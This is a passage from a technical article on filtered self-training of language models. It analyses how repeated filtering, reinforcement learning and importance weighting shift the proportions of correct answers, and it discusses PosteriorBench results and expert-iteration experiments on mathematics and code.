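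We can track the loss with H, the probability that two correct answers differ, which is 0.375 for the posterior. Let N be the number of accepted answers in the training set. Two draws from the refitted model come from the same stored answer with probability 1/N, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they come from two separate stored answers, which are independent draws from the previous model and differ with the previous probability. Averaged over many prompts, this gives

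`H_t = H_0 · (1 − 1/N)^t`

With N = 4, H falls from 0.375 to 0.02 after ten rounds, when about 95% of prompts have only one answer left. With N = 32, it falls to 0.27 over the same ten rounds. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. Three rounds with N = 10 would also reduce H to 0.27 if the network fitted its data exactly.

When N varies, each round multiplies H by its own factor. A round with only two accepted answers halves H, and a thousand accepted answers in the next round don't restore it. H therefore falls most on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.05, 32 draws yield 1.6 correct answers on average. Of the prompts that get at least one correct answer at this rate, 40% get exactly one, and if the model fits that answer exactly, it collapses completely on that prompt after one round.

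The expected share of A in a sample equals its share in the model that produced the sample, so drift does not favour A, and the average over prompts stays at 75% from round to round. Once each prompt has a single answer left, that average is the fraction of prompts on which only A remains. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives the same rule for any process with two outcomes, showing that each becomes the only one left with a probability equal to its starting share.

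Out of 1,000 such prompts, A therefore wins on about 750 and B on about 250. A developer who pools the answers finds the 3-to-1 ratio that the posterior predicts, even though the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. The developer has to sample each prompt several times to detect the collapse.

### Limits of the drift model

The formula treats every prompt as a separate population, but one network answers them all. Suppose A and B are general methods, such as algebra or trial and error, and both work on 1,000 problems with four accepted answers each. The network's overall preference between them then depends on 4,000 answers instead of four, and ten rounds at N = 4,000 reduce H by only a quarter of one per cent. If the sample for one prompt misses B, training on the other prompts can restore it, but this doesn't protect an answer that is specific to one prompt.

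Shared parameters can also make prompts drift together, and then the average no longer stays at 75%. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that sharing turns early random advantages into a feedback loop across all prompts. But it analyses training in which the most common answer counts as correct. Unlike a fixed test, that reward directly favours popular answers, so we can infer little from its result about the size of the effect here.

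Networks don't copy their training data exactly either. Gilestro ran several kinds through the same loop without any filter. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. When it trained only on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. A language model that behaves like the sequence networks might still produce B after a round that missed it, although not in the right proportion.

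The formula also assumes that each round draws fresh random numbers. *Break Step* (2026) shows that the software running a language model may instead replay the same ones in every round. Of eight language-model checkpoints trained on their own unfiltered outputs, seven lost vocabulary variety when the numbers were replayed. All seven kept it when each generation had an independent random seed, and five of the eight then drifted only slowly. A developer who sees variety vanish within a few rounds should rule out replayed random numbers before blaming drift.

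Suresh and colleagues prove that a word survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k), where λ is the number of times it occurred in the original data. A word with 1,000 occurrences has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time when there are many samples, as there are for common words in a large corpus. But filtered self-training may have only a few accepted answers for each prompt. With N = 4, B survives ten rounds on only about 28% of prompts.

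Published finite-sample analyses that include a filter mostly address a different problem. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) both study linear regression, where there is one true relationship to estimate and the verifier supplies outside information about it. In the 2025 paper's simulation of 60 rounds, with samples growing from 100 to 5,500, a stricter verifier made the estimate converge faster. In a single round of retraining, a slightly biased verifier still improved the estimate, but a badly biased one made it worse. A test that accepts both A and B supplies no such information about their proportions, so it cannot correct drift between them.

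### Fresh samples after every small step

Suppose the developer has unlimited samples, which removes the sampling noise, but takes only a small training step before drawing new answers from the changed model, as in reinforcement learning. By the REINFORCE identity, each step then follows the gradient of the success rate s.

Give A, B and the wrong answers one logit each, written z_A, z_B and z_W. The model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If t measures the amount of training, the gradient of s moves the logits at these rates:

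`dz_A/dt = p_A · (1 − s)`

`dz_B/dt = p_B · (1 − s)`

`dz_W/dt = −s · (1 − s)`

The logit of each correct answer rises at a rate proportional to that answer's current probability. A's logit at first rises three times as fast as B's. This increases the odds of A to B, so A's logit then rises more than three times as fast as B's.

Two quantities stay constant during training, and they are enough to find the result without a simulation. The three rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant. The probabilities p_A and p_B are exp(z_A) and exp(z_B) divided by the same total, so multiplying A's rate by exp(−z_A) gives the same number as multiplying B's rate by exp(−z_B). The difference exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) is therefore also constant.

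Let a, b and w be the exponentials of the three logits, starting at the base model's probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The two constants are then

`1/b − 1/a = 1/0.1 − 1/0.3 = 6.67`

`a · b · w = 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018`

When the success rate reaches 99%, w equals (a + b)/99. Solving the equations gives a = 3.45 and b = 0.144, so A makes up 96% of the correct answers.

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on a frozen set of accepted answers from the base model, again with unlimited samples.

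| Success rate | A's share with fresh samples after every step | A's share with frozen base-model samples |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (base model) | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 79% |
| 80% | 85% | 81% |
| 90% | 89% | 79% |
| 95% | 92% | 77% |
| 99% | 96% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 98.7% | 75% |

The two methods begin almost identically. With frozen samples, A rises to about 81% and then falls back to 75%, because the data still contain one B for every three As. With fresh samples, the data change along with the model, so A does not fall back. By the time the model trained on fresh samples reaches a 99% success rate, it gives B only 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the base model. The chance of seeing B at least once in eight draws falls from 57% to 28%, whereas exact conditioning would raise it to 90%.

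Stopping early on frozen samples does limited damage as long as the developer returns to the base model's answers. But if the first round stops at an 80% success rate and the second round instead draws from the resulting model, the second round's target gives A 81%, and perfect training from then on keeps it there.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Take a prompt that the base model gets right one time in a thousand, with A and B again in the ratio 3 to 1. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, A has 99.8% of the successes, because the success rate has risen much further and the feedback has acted throughout. If the two answers instead start at 51 to 49 and the initial success rate is 40%, A has only 55% of the successes when the rate reaches 99%.

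This also applies to popular variants of reinforcement learning. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, on a single prompt, Dr. GRPO (GRPO without division by the standard deviation) and maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning follow the same average path through the logits at different speeds. The first two columns of the table therefore apply to both. Their proof, like the calculation here, uses a separate logit for each answer and no parameters shared between answers.

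### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest published claim about this feedback. They derive the same flow for rewards of any size. With a_i for the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward, the log-odds of two outcomes change at the rate

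`d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j`

They conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably makes a model collapse onto a few outcomes, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

The equation agrees with the calculation above, but it doesn't support Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that the odds of A to B grow exponentially with training. With a yes-or-no reward, the advantage of a correct answer is 1 − s, which shrinks to zero as the success rate s approaches 1, so the odds eventually grow only as the square root of the amount of training. They are 24 to 1 at a success rate of 99% and about 230 to 1 at 99.99%. Complete collapse happens only in the mathematical limit, and a model is still far from it if its developer stops training at 90%.

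The optimisation algorithm also matters. The natural policy gradient measures step size by the change in probabilities instead of logits, and it moves each logit at a rate equal to the advantage alone. A and B have the same advantage, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1 even as the success rate reaches 100%. Sinha and colleagues say in their abstract that the log-odds change in line with the difference in reward, which is true of the natural gradient but not of the flow in their theorem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses both flows for rewards that depend on how often each answer appears in a group of samples. The optimisers that developers use on large networks follow neither flow exactly, so we can't tell from this calculation how fast a real model narrows.

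A KL penalty also changes the distribution that training converges to, because its target keeps the base model's ratio of A to B. The equation leaves out the pull back toward that ratio, although with a small penalty the pull may be too weak to restore the ratio within a realistic amount of training.

More precisely, expected reward permits collapse and the plain gradient causes it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) take roughly this view in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They show that sampling determines which correct answer comes to dominate, because the objective doesn't favor any of them. They also connect the feedback to sampling noise. If A and B start with exactly equal probability, the average update keeps them equal, but a finite batch almost always contains more of one than the other, and the next update amplifies the difference. In their simulation with three equally likely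 correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

Under pure drift, A wins on three prompts in four and its pooled share stays at 75%, whereas under the gradient's feedback the answer that starts ahead wins on almost every prompt, so the pooled share rises. Larger batches reduce drift but don't change the feedback. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 24 in their reinforcement-learning runs, the probability that two correct answers differ stayed close to zero, at 0.004 with 16 and 0.008 with 24. This fits the feedback explanation, though a 50% increase in samples is a weak test.

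### Sampling from the base model and keeping old answers

The surest remedy for both problems is to draw every round's answers from the base model. With unlimited samples this is the frozen case, so training ends at 75%. With N accepted answers per round, each round has its own sampling error, but the errors don't build up. However, each accepted answer still takes 1/Z draws.

A cheaper remedy is to keep the accepted answers from all earlier rounds and train on the whole pool. After t rounds, the newest answers make up only 1/t of the pool, so their noise moves A's share only 1/t as far and adds only 1/t² as much variance. The formula for H becomes

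`H_t = H_0 · (1 − 1/N) · (1 − 1/(4N)) · (1 − 1/(9N)) · …`

This product doesn't shrink to zero. With N = 4, H settles at 0.24.

Dohmatob and colleagues showed for linear regression that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when each round replaces the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) extended their argument to prove that when data accumulate, the error is never more than π²/6 times the error after the first round. This factor, about 1.645, is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of statistical models with large samples. Neither analysis includes a filter, but a perfect yes-or-no test accepts everything once the model has stopped making errors, so the same arithmetic applies to A and B.

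The table shows the average H after ten rounds. The posterior's value is 0.375.

| Where the training answers come from | N = 4 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model, old answers discarded | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Latest model, old answers discarded, sample grows by N each round | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Latest model, all answers kept | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Base model, old answers discarded | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Base model, all answers kept | 0.37 | 0.37 |

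Keeping old answers preserves the first round's sample, including its sampling errors. With N = 4, the first sample contains no B on 32% of prompts, and the pool can never supply one for those prompts. Keeping old answers also reduces the error from partial training without removing it. If the first round stops early with A at 81%, the second round's pool combines a sample with A at 75% and a sample with A at 81%. If the second and later rounds train perfectly, A stays at 78% instead of 81%.

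Mixing some base-model answers into each round has a similar effect. Gilestro shows that preserving variety depends on the number of reference samples per round, not their share of the training set. One reference sample among many others keeps about two thirds of the reference distribution's H, and ten keep about 95%. With 32 answers from the latest model in each round, adding one accepted base-model answer would hold H at 0.25 indefinitely. Preserving a rare answer takes more base-model answers, since one that makes up 1% of the posterior appears in a batch of 100 only 63% of the time.

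These calculations assume exact fitting, and an earlier experiment on trained language models was less encouraging. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) trained models on an expanding data set that combined generated text with fresh data. The fresh data slowed the loss of variety over 50 generations but didn't stop it. The experiment measured how much whole texts differed, not the proportions of correct answers, so it doesn't contradict the formula. But it suggests that a real network can lose variety for reasons the formula leaves out.

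### Importance weights

The developer can also draw from the latest model, p, and give each accepted answer y the importance weight p0(y)/p(y). In the three-logit calculation, the rates become

`dz_A/dt = 0.3 − 0.4 · p_A = 0.4 · (0.75 − p_A)`

`dz_B/dt = 0.1 − 0.4 · p_B = 0.4 · (0.25 − p_B)`

These rates equal those for fine-tuning on frozen base-model samples, multiplied by the pass rate of 0.4. The weighted method therefore follows the path in the last column of the earlier table and ends at 75%, even though all its samples come from the changing model.

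The correction is exact only on average. If B's probability has fallen to 0.01 and A's has risen to 0.98, a batch of 32 answers contains no B about 72% of the time, and weighting cannot correct for a missing answer. When B does appear, its weight is 10 and A's is about 0.3, so a single B counts as much as about 33 As and changes the update sharply. The weights of long texts vary even more. If the latest model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a log-probability 0.01 nats higher than the base model does, the weight of the whole answer shrinks by a factor of about 22,000.

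Sinha and colleagues propose a different weight, 1/p(y), which they call inverse probability scaling. For two correct answers with equal rewards, the rates become

`dz_A/dt = 1 − 2 · p_A` and `dz_B/dt = 1 − 2 · p_B`

Both logits stop changing when each answer has a probability of 0.5. In general, the method's target is probabilities proportional to reward, so equally correct answers get equal probability. The method removes the feedback, but it replaces the base model's proportions instead of restoring them.

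One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded endings, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO reached the first ending almost every time, while the one trained with inverse scaling reached both at similar frequencies. If the starting policy made every route equally likely, conditioning on success would have kept the ratio between the endings at 5 to 1.

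In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate p(y) as the fraction of the current group of G samples that have outcome y. They divide each copy's reward by 5/G if the outcome appears five times and by 1/G if it appears once, so the total is G in both cases. Before GRPO's usual rescaling, the method therefore gives each distinct correct answer in a group the same total weight, as Yuan and colleagues did by removing duplicates.

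Sinha and colleagues compared inverse scaling with GRPO by training Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on three kinds of puzzle with a complete list of valid answers. They measured the fraction of the list that the model's samples recovered. With GRPO, the model recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the three-dimensional structures and 10% of the logical expressions. With inverse scaling, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. An even split among valid answers is close to ideal for this measure, so the results are good evidence that inverse scaling restores coverage, but they don't test calibration to the posterior. With groups of only four samples, inverse scaling recovered 17.6% of the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO did.

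Lochab and colleagues also aim for an even split, but they estimate the weights from the model's own probabilities and rescale them to add up to one within each batch. This keeps any single weight from becoming very large, but introduces a bias that shrinks as the number of correct answers in the batch grows. When a batch contains only one correct answer, that answer's rescaled weight is 1 whatever its probability, so the correction has no effect on the hard prompts where drift is fastest.

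## Experiments that measure distance from a known posterior

The drift formulas treat a model as a short list of answers with a probability for each. To test the formulas on a trained language model, an experimenter needs the base model's pass rate, samples from its posterior, and the probability that each model gives to each text. The experimenter can compute the probabilities exactly from the models and get the rest by rejection sampling, which is practical if the texts are short and a program can check them quickly.

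### The design of PosteriorBench

Xun and colleagues built their benchmark, PosteriorBench, in this way. They took 20 short messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and drew 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They sampled at temperature 1 with every token allowed and cut responses off at 50 tokens. They then used text searches to label the billion responses for seven behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character.

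The responses that show a behaviour are exact draws from the posterior, and their share of all responses accurately estimates the pass rate Z. Of the 140 prompt-behaviour pairs, 108 produced at least 500 passing responses. Xun and colleagues set aside 250 passing responses from each of these for scoring and chose 21 pairs as tasks, with pass rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

A method has to turn the base model into a sampler whose responses pass at least 10% of the time. Its score is the forward and reverse KL among passing responses, with each response's contribution to forward KL capped at 50 nats. A sampler below 10% gets the score of a dummy that always returns the same passing response, about 50 nats of forward KL. Xun and colleagues measure a method's compute by the number of responses it generates, scores or trains on, and they call each of these an inference.

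The base model would score zero on both divergences, because discarding its failed samples leaves samples from the posterior. It falls short on the benchmark only because its samples succeed too rarely. Any divergence in the results is therefore distortion that a method introduced while raising the success rate.

### One round on exact samples

The simplest method that Xun and colleagues tested is a single round of filtered self-training. They used a quarter of each budget for training and the rest for drawing responses. With a budget of about a million inferences, the median task yielded 304 passing responses, and with about four million it yielded 1,221. On the rarest task, 750,000 draws yield only about eight passing responses.

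Results kept improving as the budget grew. On a task with a pass rate of 2.5%, where the response had to contain an em dash, forward KL fell to 0.4 nats and reverse KL to 0.3 at the largest budget. On a task with a pass rate of 0.006%, where the model had to swear while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", forward KL was 3.1 nats and reverse KL was 4.3 at that budget. A forward KL of 3.1 means that, among passing responses, the trained model typically gives a response from the posterior about 1/22 of the probability it should have. Spread over 50 tokens, the error is only 0.06 nats per token.

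These divergences compare whole texts. Grouping texts by method cannot increase a divergence, so a score of zero would guarantee that the ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 1. With a score of 0.4, A's share of the correct answers in the running example could be anywhere from about 31% to 98%. A score of 3.1 could come entirely from changes in wording that leave the ratio of A to B unchanged.

Training longer made the model pass more often but took it further from the posterior among passing responses. With about half a million inferences, fine-tuning reached a median success rate of 24%, with average divergences of 10.0 forward and 17.2 reverse. Xun and colleagues then lowered the required success rate to 1%, which let them submit earlier checkpoints. The median success rate fell to 7.9%, and the divergences fell to 4.6 and 7.4. With unlimited samples, longer training would restore the right proportions,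 but with a few hundred samples it probably makes the model memorise them.

The drift formulas assume that a model copies its training set exactly. Xun and colleagues included such a copy as a control, called Replay, which returns a random training response. None of the held-out responses appeared in any training set, so Replay's forward KL is at the cap of 50 on every task. At budgets of one, two and four million inferences, the fine-tuned model had lower divergence than Replay in both directions on every task. The fine-tuned model had therefore given probability to passing texts outside its training set, so the formulas overstate how quickly a real model loses texts. These results don't show whether it also keeps a rare method, because the new texts may all be variations on the common one.

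Part of the remaining distance may be unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that for some base models and tests, no practical language model can match the posterior. Their proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some puzzles have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. If the base model writes a puzzle and then a guess at the solution, and the test checks the guess, conditioning on success removes every puzzle without a solution. A model that matched the posterior would therefore have to determine whether a puzzle was solvable while writing it. The theorem concerns worst cases and doesn't limit how close a model can come on ordinary problems.

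### Asking for the behaviour in a prompt

Asking for the behaviour in a prompt takes less compute. For each task, Xun and colleagues had another language model write up to 131,072 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message, and then chose one with a scoring rule. The results improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences, and fine-tuning caught up after about a million. Of the rules they compared, choosing the prompt with the highest success rate gave the least faithful responses across all 108 pairs. The best rule used each prompt's reverse KL, estimated from the responses that prompt produced.

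For the question about "get sandbagged", the chosen prompt made the model swear 28% of the time, but the forward KL was 25 nats. The posterior consists largely of ordinary dictionary-style explanations that contain a swear word, whereas the prompted model shouted at the user.

STaR's hints would give samples from the posterior only if the model responded to them as Bayes' rule requires, and here the model's response to a direct request was very different from that. Kim and colleagues saw a similar distortion when they prompted Gemma-2B to use the word "amazing". The prompted model put the word near the start of the text, whereas the word was spread fairly evenly through the base model's accepted samples. Requesting a word is a different kind of hint from giving the answer to a question, so the distortion in STaR may be larger or smaller.

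Xun and colleagues found two partial remedies. The first was to choose at random among up to 16 good prompts, which lowered forward KL because the prompts together covered more of the posterior. The second was to average a sampler's next-token probabilities with the base model's at the start of each response, then let the base model finish. This lowered both divergences for every method they tried it on.

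### Correcting for samples from a changing model

Several methods avoid most of the base model's failed draws by sampling from the model in training instead, and correct for the difference.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced generation with distributional control (GDC), which is repeated filtering with importance weights. GDC draws responses from a saved copy r of the model and trains on those that pass, giving each one the weight p0(y)/r(y). The saved copy starts as the base model p0, so every weight is 1 at first and GDC begins as ordinary filtered fine-tuning. At intervals, GDC estimates the forward KL from the posterior to the saved copy and to the trained model, and replaces the copy with the trained model if the trained model is closer. If passing responses are rare, GDC has little to train on at first, and its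 estimates of which model is closer are unreliable.

A developer can also use the method to target chosen proportions. Khalifa and colleagues started with a model that wrote about women in 7% of its biographies and set a target of 50%. Training raised the share to about 36%.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalised an earlier relative of GDC. Their method, f-DPG, draws from the current model π at every step and can minimise any of a family of divergences. It treats each response as if it had earned a reward that depends on u = p*(y)/π(y), the ratio of its posterior probability to its current one:

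`forward KL: reward = u`

`Jensen–Shannon: reward = ln((1 + u)/2)`

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Reverse KL is unusable here because a pass-or-fail target makes it infinite.

If the first passing response appears on the 10,000th draw, the method estimates Z at one in 10,000, so u is 10,000 for that response and zero for the others. Under forward KL, these values are the rewards, so the update mostly teaches the model to repeat that one text. Under Jensen–Shannon, the rewards are 8.5 and −0.69, which makes the update much less extreme.

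GFlowNet fine-tuning, from *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), trains a model until the probability of each complete text is proportional to a reward R. For the posterior, R(y) is p0(y) · v(y). The method assigns a "flow" F to every opening part of a text, equal to the reward for stopping there divided by the model's probability of stopping there. Training then reduces violations of

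`F(first i tokens) × π(tokens i+1 to j) = F(first j tokens)`

The loss involves logarithms, so Xun and colleagues gave failing responses a reward of 10⁻⁸ · p0(y) instead of zero. Until a response passes, every reward used in training is therefore proportional to the base model's probability of that response. The base model satisfies the equation exactly for such rewards, so the loss is zero and the model doesn't change.

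*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced contrastive twist learning. It leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small additional network, the twist ψ, to adjust its choice of each token:

`new probability of a token ∝ base probability × ψ(text so far, with that token)`

If ψ equals the base model's chance of eventually passing after that token, this is Russo's formula for conditioning one choice on success, and the adjusted model samples exactly from the posterior. Training raises ψ on partial texts from the posterior and lowers it on partial texts to which the current twist gives too much weight. Both adjustments are estimated from the adjusted model's own responses, using importance weights. A batch without a passing response provides no information about the behaviour for training the twist.

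Xun and colleagues point out that several of these methods originally used a graded signal, such as a classifier's probability or a likelihood, which can guide training before any sample passes. PosteriorBench gives them only pass or fail, as filtered self-training usually does.

### How the methods compare

None of the four methods clearly beat fine-tuning on the base model's accepted samples at the same budget. GFlowNet fine-tuning came closest, with a slightly lower average reverse KL at its largest budget, but the difference was less than one standard error.

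The table shows one run of each method on the question about "get sandbagged". The last column uses Kim and colleagues' formula to combine the success rate with the forward KL among passing responses. The true totals may be higher because of the cap.

| Model | Success rate | Forward KL among passing responses | Reverse KL among passing responses | Total forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.006% | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
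| Fine-tuned on base model's accepted samples | 18% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 88% | 9.1 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 80% | 20.3 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Chosen prompt | 28% | 25.1 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| GDC | 16% | 49.7 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Prompting, twist learning and GDC left the model further from the posterior than the base model was, as measured by total forward KL. They raised the success rate by a factor of thousands, but distorting the distribution of passing responses increased the KL by more than the higher success rate reduced it. Xun and colleagues also published scores and sample responses for four other tasks. By the same calculation, the ordinary and GFlowNet fine-tuned models are closer to the posterior than the base model on all five tasks, and the prompted model is further away.

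The GFlowNet model shows signs of mode collapse. Its reverse KL is lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning but its forward KL is three times as high, so its responses are plausible under the posterior but cover less of it. The same pattern appears on two of the other four tasks, possibly because the method stores the passing responses that are most likely under the base model and trains on them repeatedly. In theory this doesn't change the target, but it affects what a model learns in limited training.

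Most of the failures happened because passing responses were rare. At about half a million inferences, GFlowNet fine-tuning fell short of the 10% success rate in 10 of its 63 runs, twist learning in 6, GDC in 2 and the forward-KL version of f-DPG in 19. All of these failures were on tasks with a pass rate below 1%, and most were on tasks below one in 10,000. Ordinary fine-tuning never failed at that budget. Most of the failed f-DPG runs met a lower requirement of 1%, but few of the others did, because most of the samplers that still failed produced no passing response in 1,024 attempts.

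Xun and colleagues also used the samplers to estimate Z, applying importance weights to 960 responses from each. The best prompt methods levelled off at average errors of 3 to 4.5 nats, or a factor of roughly 20 to 90 in Z. Fine-tuning with the largest budget was off by 1.4 nats, or a factor of about four.

### Conflicting results from earlier experiments

Kim and colleagues found the opposite ranking. One of their tests required the word "amazing" (0.23% pass rate), and the other required a happy ending to a story with an unhappy start (0.5%). Fine-tuning on accepted base-model samples improved and then stalled, while the forward-KL version of f-DPG kept improving and finished closer to the posterior. f-DPG did even better when training began with samples from a model prompted to pass the test.

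They attribute the stall to too few accepted samples and to the growing gap between the trained model and the base model that generates those samples. The shortage is the more convincing explanation, because the base model's accepted samples are exact draws from the posterior no matter how far the trained model has moved.

The higher pass rates in Kim and colleagues' tests can explain only part of the disagreement. In PosteriorBench, ordinary fine-tuning had its largest advantage on tasks with pass rates below one in 1,000, lower than in either of those tests. But on the em-dash task, which has a 2.5% pass rate, the forward-KL version of f-DPG scored 6.9 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.4. Differences in training settings probably matter too, so neither experiment shows which method is better in general.

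Go and colleagues compared divergences by training GPT-2 to include a given word in its texts, using words that normally appear in between one in 1,000 and eight in a million of them. The forward-KL version ended further from the posterior than the others, even when forward KL was the measure. They suspect that its extreme rewards were the cause. The Jensen–Shannon version was often the best across their experiments, but it had no such advantage in PosteriorBench. Go and colleagues estimated the divergences from the trained model's own samples, whereas Xun and colleagues used held-out posterior samples. Xun and colleagues note that a model's own samples can miss parts of the posterior that it rarely produces. An estimate based on those samples is therefore more likely to miss mode collapse than other faults.

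In one check, Go and colleagues used reverse KL to train a network on a target it could match exactly, which required a target that gives every text a nonzero probability. Variety fell sharply at first, but the model then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This supports the view that reverse KL causes lasting mode collapse only when the network cannot match the target or training stops too soon.

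Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with reinforcement learning in 17 experiments on GPT-2. GDC moved steadily towards the posterior and ended closer to it than any reinforcement-learning method did, although on average some of its responses still failed after 30,000 steps. In one experiment, a classifier had to judge the text "very positive". Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produced a model that wrote one sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another 3,560 times. The GDC examples shown in the paper each appeared only once.

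The target under a KL penalty is calibrated to the posterior. GDC's varied output suggests that GPT-2's posterior isn't concentrated on two sentences, so the collapse to two sentences must have come from the training process. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model ending up far from a calibrated target.

### Longer responses, larger models and repeated rounds

Xun and colleagues also tried responses of up to 2,048 tokens, with language models judging whether the small model encouraged suicide or claimed to have a body. Every method did worse than on the main tasks, partly because KL divergence adds up over tokens. They fine-tuned on 696 accepted responses for encouraging suicide, repeated 814 times, and 2,860 for claiming to have a body, repeated 198 times. The model reached a 10% success rate only after it had overfitted. When they required only a 1% success rate, they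 could stop much earlier, and fine-tuning then had the lowest divergence in both directions for claiming to have a body.

The experiments on models of 27 and 31 billion parameters used only methods that leave the weights unchanged, because training was too expensive. They therefore don't show whether a large model fine-tuned on accepted samples stays closer to its posterior.

The tasks also differ from ordinary filtered self-training in ways that could affect drift. Mentioning a goblin is a rare behaviour rather than a correct solution, and the benchmark doesn't group responses into methods like A and B. Each task trains a separate model on a single prompt, so training on other prompts can't restore a lost method or spread a bias. Developers often filter answers with pass rates well above 1%, where accepted samples take few attempts to get and the tested training methods did best.

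None of these experiments tests plain repeated filtering, where each round trains on the latest model's accepted answers without weighting them. Khalifa, Go, Kim and their colleagues all track divergence from the posterior during training, but only for methods that correct their samples or draw them from the base model. PosteriorBench's billion labelled responses are public, so a researcher could test this directly by running GDC with and without its importance weights and scoring each checkpoint against the held-out responses. The difference between the two runs would show how much drift comes from filtering the latest model's answers without correction.

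## Training experiments on mathematics, code and formal proofs

Developers use filtered self-training mainly to make models better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Experiments on these tasks report accuracy, often after every round. Most use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes, to measure variety.

### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability s, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^k, so

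`pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k`

A benchmark score is the average of this number over all the problems. The formula doesn't depend on which correct answers the model gives. In the running example, the base model has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@8 of 98%. The posterior, the even split and the model that gives only A all score 100% at every k.

Pass@k on a problem can therefore fall only if the success rate on that problem falls. Exact conditioning never lowers a success rate, so a fall on a training problem would mean that the model had moved away from the posterior. The developer never filtered answers to unseen problems, so scores on them depend on what the network carries over from other problems. A model that has shifted from method B to method A throughout its training set may fail an unseen problem that only B can solve. Unrelated causes, such as overfitting, could have the same effect. A fall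 on unseen problems shows lost coverage, meaning that the model can solve fewer problems, but it doesn't show that the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers to one problem has changed.

Coverage can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose the base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one sample per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 26%. With four samples the base model is slightly ahead, and with 256 it averages 99.7%, compared with 50% for the trained model. Curves that cross like this indicate that success rates have moved towards 0 and 1. They are compatible with any ratio of A to B on the problem that the trained model still solves.

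A large k also rewards guessing if the test checks only a final number. A model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. Formal proofs avoid this problem because Lean checks every step.

### Gains per round in ReST-EM

In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old, and reported results after each round. On MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems for training, most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model solved 41.0% of the unseen problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. The first round also gave most of the gain on APPS, a set of programming problems, but further rounds lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval, another programming benchmark. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising during those rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would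 affect APPS more because they had only 2,342 training problems for it.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the largest model had a higher pass@k after training than before at every k they tried, and the gap was usually widest at k = 1. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples gave 48.8% accuracy on MATH after training, compared with 44.0% for the base model. Success rates rose at every level of difficulty, most on problems the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. These results fit the conditioning account, which predicts higher success rates. Singh and colleagues present pass@k as a check on diversity, but it cannot show whether the model kept its less common methods.

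They also tested a single, larger round of training on samples from the base model. Comparing this with ordinary rounds, which sample from the latest model, comes close to isolating that sampling as a cause of drift. The single round reached 40.3% on MATH, against 41.9% for three ordinary rounds, but the difference is small and they measured only accuracy. In another experiment, accuracy dropped slightly when they increased the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000. They attributed the drop to variation between runs, but didn't have the resources to repeat them.

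### Expert iteration against reinforcement learning

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared filtered self-training with two alternatives, using Meta's Llama 2 models and mostly the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. In their version of expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per problem at temperature 1, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and added the rest to the solutions from earlier rounds. They then retrained the original model on the whole collection, and repeated the process until validation accuracy stopped rising.

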